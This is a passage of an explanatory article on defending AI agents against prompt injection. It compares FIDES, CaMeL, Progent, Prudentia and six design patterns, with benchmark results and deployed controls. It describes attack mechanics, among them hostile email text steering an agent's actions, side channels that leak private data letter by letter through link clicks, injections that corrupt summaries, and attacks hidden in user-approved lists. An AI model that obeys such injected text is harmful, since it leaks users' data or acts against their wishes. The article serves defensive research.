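Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, also labels data and checks each action against a policy. When the agent combines data, the result keeps the restrictions of every source. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted text is untrusted. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one file and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

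FIDES applies two main policies. Untrusted text must not influence the choice of a consequential action, and data may go only to people allowed to read it. To follow the first, FIDES hides untrusted text in variables, which the planning model can pass to a tool without seeing their contents.

CaMeL makes its whole plan before it reads anything, but FIDES can change its plan along the way. Suppose the user asks FIDES to add a meeting to the calendar if the inbox contains a request for one. The planner can have a quarantined model read the mail and answer only yes or no. An attacker could turn a "no" into a "yes" and cause an unwanted calendar entry, but a yes or no can't carry a new instruction. The planner can also read the email itself, but FIDES then treats everything the planner does as untrusted and blocks consequential actions.

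Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They counted 152 successful injections against a basic agent, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks turned off, and none with them on. Hiding the text therefore stopped most of the attacks, and the policy checks stopped the rest. But labeling was easier in this test than it would be for a company, which doesn't know which fields future attacks will use. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it, so no attack could arrive in a field that FIDES trusted.

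The policies reduced the share of tasks the basic agent completed from 84% to 42%, averaged over AgentDojo's four settings. FIDES completed 50% with the policies. On travel tasks, using a stronger model raised FIDES's completion rate from 41% with GPT-4o to 68% with OpenAI's o1, which was better at working with hidden variables.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to build agents on the same principle, that untrusted text an agent has read must not be able to cause it to take a consequential action.

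| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Influence the pick, if it is in the request itself |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside text | Change the contents of an email in the plan |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
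| Dual model | A privileged model handles text by reference, and only a quarantined one reads it | Change the text behind the reference |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program in advance, as in CaMeL | Change the data that the program uses |
| Context minimization | The system removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the steps before the removal |

Each pattern makes an agent less flexible. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that agents meant to do anything a user asks can be reliably safe with current models. They applied the six patterns to ten example products. A customer service chatbot could use the strictest pattern, the action selector, but only the dual-model pattern suited a software engineering agent.

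### What the defenses miss and how researchers have tested them

LaunchSafe's survey compares seven systems that enforce security outside the model, including CaMeL and FIDES. All seven restrict the agent's actions, but only three fully cover data confidentiality. Most also handle side channels poorly. A side channel reveals information through what the agent does, as when ChatGPT spelled out private data by opening one harmless link per letter. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two working side channels in their own system.

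FIDES has this weakness too. It tracks data that the agent copies from one place to another, but not what an observer could work out from the order of the agent's actions. Costa and colleagues considered a stricter rule but rejected it because an agent that had read anything private could take almost no action visible to outsiders.

The survey's main criticism is that researchers have tested these defenses mostly on fixed attacks. Many filters and trained models earned good scores this way before adaptive attacks broke them. The survey's summary overstates the problem by saying that every system has been tested only on fixed attacks, but the paper also mentions that Progent's developers tried adaptive attacks on their own system.

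LaunchSafe also ran a small test of Progent, which limits the tools an agent may use for each request. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

| Condition | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 25.8% | 45.2% |
| Progent, standard attack | 4.2% | 27.1% |
| Progent, adaptive attack | 2.6% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one, probably because the polite wording meant to fool Progent also made the agent less likely to obey. LaunchSafe acknowledges that its low figure may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defense. It is also building a product on this kind of defense, so it has an interest in the result. Ma and colleagues' stronger attack on Progent also rarely succeeded, which is better evidence that the approach withstands attacks.

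*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, got less encouraging results when it adapted Progent and part of CaMeL to a coding agent that writes free-form shell commands instead of calling a fixed set of tools. The CaMeL-style check barely changed how often attacks succeeded. With the Progent version, the success rate of attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 6.5% to 27.1%, and the agent lost 64% to 75% of its usefulness on three of the four models with usefulness scores. These results suggest that a policy check is hard to add to an agent that can write any command. They don't show that CaMeL itself fails, because the version tested left out the interpreter and the quarantined model, and the paper cautions that its results apply only to its own adaptations.

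### Lost usefulness

The most common objection to these defenses is that a secure agent completes fewer tasks. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that the usual comparison is unfair, because a secure agent is marked as failing whenever it would need a person's approval, while the undefended agent can do anything without asking. Products such as GitHub Copilot already ask before most consequential actions.

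When Kolluri and colleagues required an ordinary agent to ask for approval too, the secure designs looked better. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the ordinary agent completed 24.3% of AgentDojo's tasks without any approvals, while FIDES completed 50.1%. Their own system, Prudentia, which extends FIDES by telling the planner the policies so that it can plan around them, completed 59.1%. On WASP, a set of browser tests, Prudentia blocked every attack, needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent. However, those tasks involved only commenting on a post or upvoting it, so the agent never had to base its actions on outside text.

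Some tasks require an agent to act on instructions in the content it reads. LaunchSafe's survey calls these tasks the deepest open problem, and gives the example of adding a meeting to a calendar if an email asks for one. Prudentia lets the user vouch for a whole email, so if the email lists ten jobs, the user approves once instead of ten times. But if an attacker has hidden an eleventh job in the list, that one approval covers it too.

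Kolluri and colleagues assumed that users would catch every attack they were asked to approve, which is optimistic given the approval fatigue among Claude Code's users. Users may answer more carefully when a system asks them less often, but the experiments did not include any people, so they could not test this.

### Who writes the policies

Another objection is that somebody has to label the data and write the rules. Kolluri and colleagues think that FIDES's two general policies are enough for most practical situations. David C recommends an even simpler rule, from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. An assistant that had read the bakery's newsletter could then do only what the company would let the bakery do. This would protect the lunch orders, but the assistant would lose access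 to the rest of the mailbox halfway through summarizing it.

Simple policies still depend on correct labels. According to LaunchSafe's survey, FIDES treats data as trusted if someone forgets to label it, which is the opposite of how an allowlist works. Most of these systems also trust whatever the user types, so a user who pastes in text from a hostile web page gives that text the user's authority. Progent saves developers some work by having a language model write its policies, but an attacker can then try to fool that model.

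A mistake in a policy is easier to fix than a mistake in a model, because a new rule applies however an attacker words the request. Finding everything that needs a rule is harder than writing the rule. For example, Microsoft's Copilot Cowork leaked data through messages to the user's own inbox.

### Attacks that only change the answer

None of these systems does much about an injection that corrupts an answer without triggering a forbidden action. If the bakery only wants to be first in the digest, the assistant can put it there while following every policy. CaMeL's developers say that they did not try to prevent this. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes the quarantined model return an empty summary, which FIDES then sends to the user's colleague.

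FIDES could refuse to send any text that came from an untrusted source, but then it couldn't send summaries of outside mail without approval. The damage can also be serious even if the agent never takes an action, because someone who relies on a false summary of a contract or a medical record may take a harmful action themselves.

Changes to the model are more useful here because they may stop it from following the hostile instruction. Zverev and colleagues suggest combining ASIDE with CaMeL or FIDES. This makes sense because a trained model can protect the answer most of the time, and the policies limit the damage when it fails. But neither protects the answer reliably, so prompt injection would still have no complete fix like the one for SQL injection.

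### Use in products

In March 2026, OpenAI said that it designs ChatGPT so that an attacker who manipulates the model can do only limited harm. It compared the model to a customer service worker who can issue refunds, but only up to a cap set by the company's software, because some customers will lie. ChatGPT's equivalent of the cap is Safe Url, the check on outgoing data. The small apps that ChatGPT builds also run in a sandbox meant to detect unexpected communication.

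These deployed defenses are designed for a model that will sometimes be fooled, but they are much narrower than CaMeL or FIDES. They act mainly at the point where data would leave the system. OpenAI doesn't describe labeling data throughout a task or settling the plan before ChatGPT reads anything.

LaunchSafe's survey suggests that a vendor might start with narrower controls partly because they are easier to add to an existing agent. A developer would have to rewrite the agent to use CaMeL, or replace its planner to use FIDES. Progent, at least in prototype, can sit between an agent and its tools without changes to the agent. It checks the agent's next action but doesn't track where the data came from. It could block a payment tool that the task doesn't need. If the task requires sending an email, Progent can check the address against its rules, but it can't tell whether the address came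 from the user or from the bakery's newsletter.
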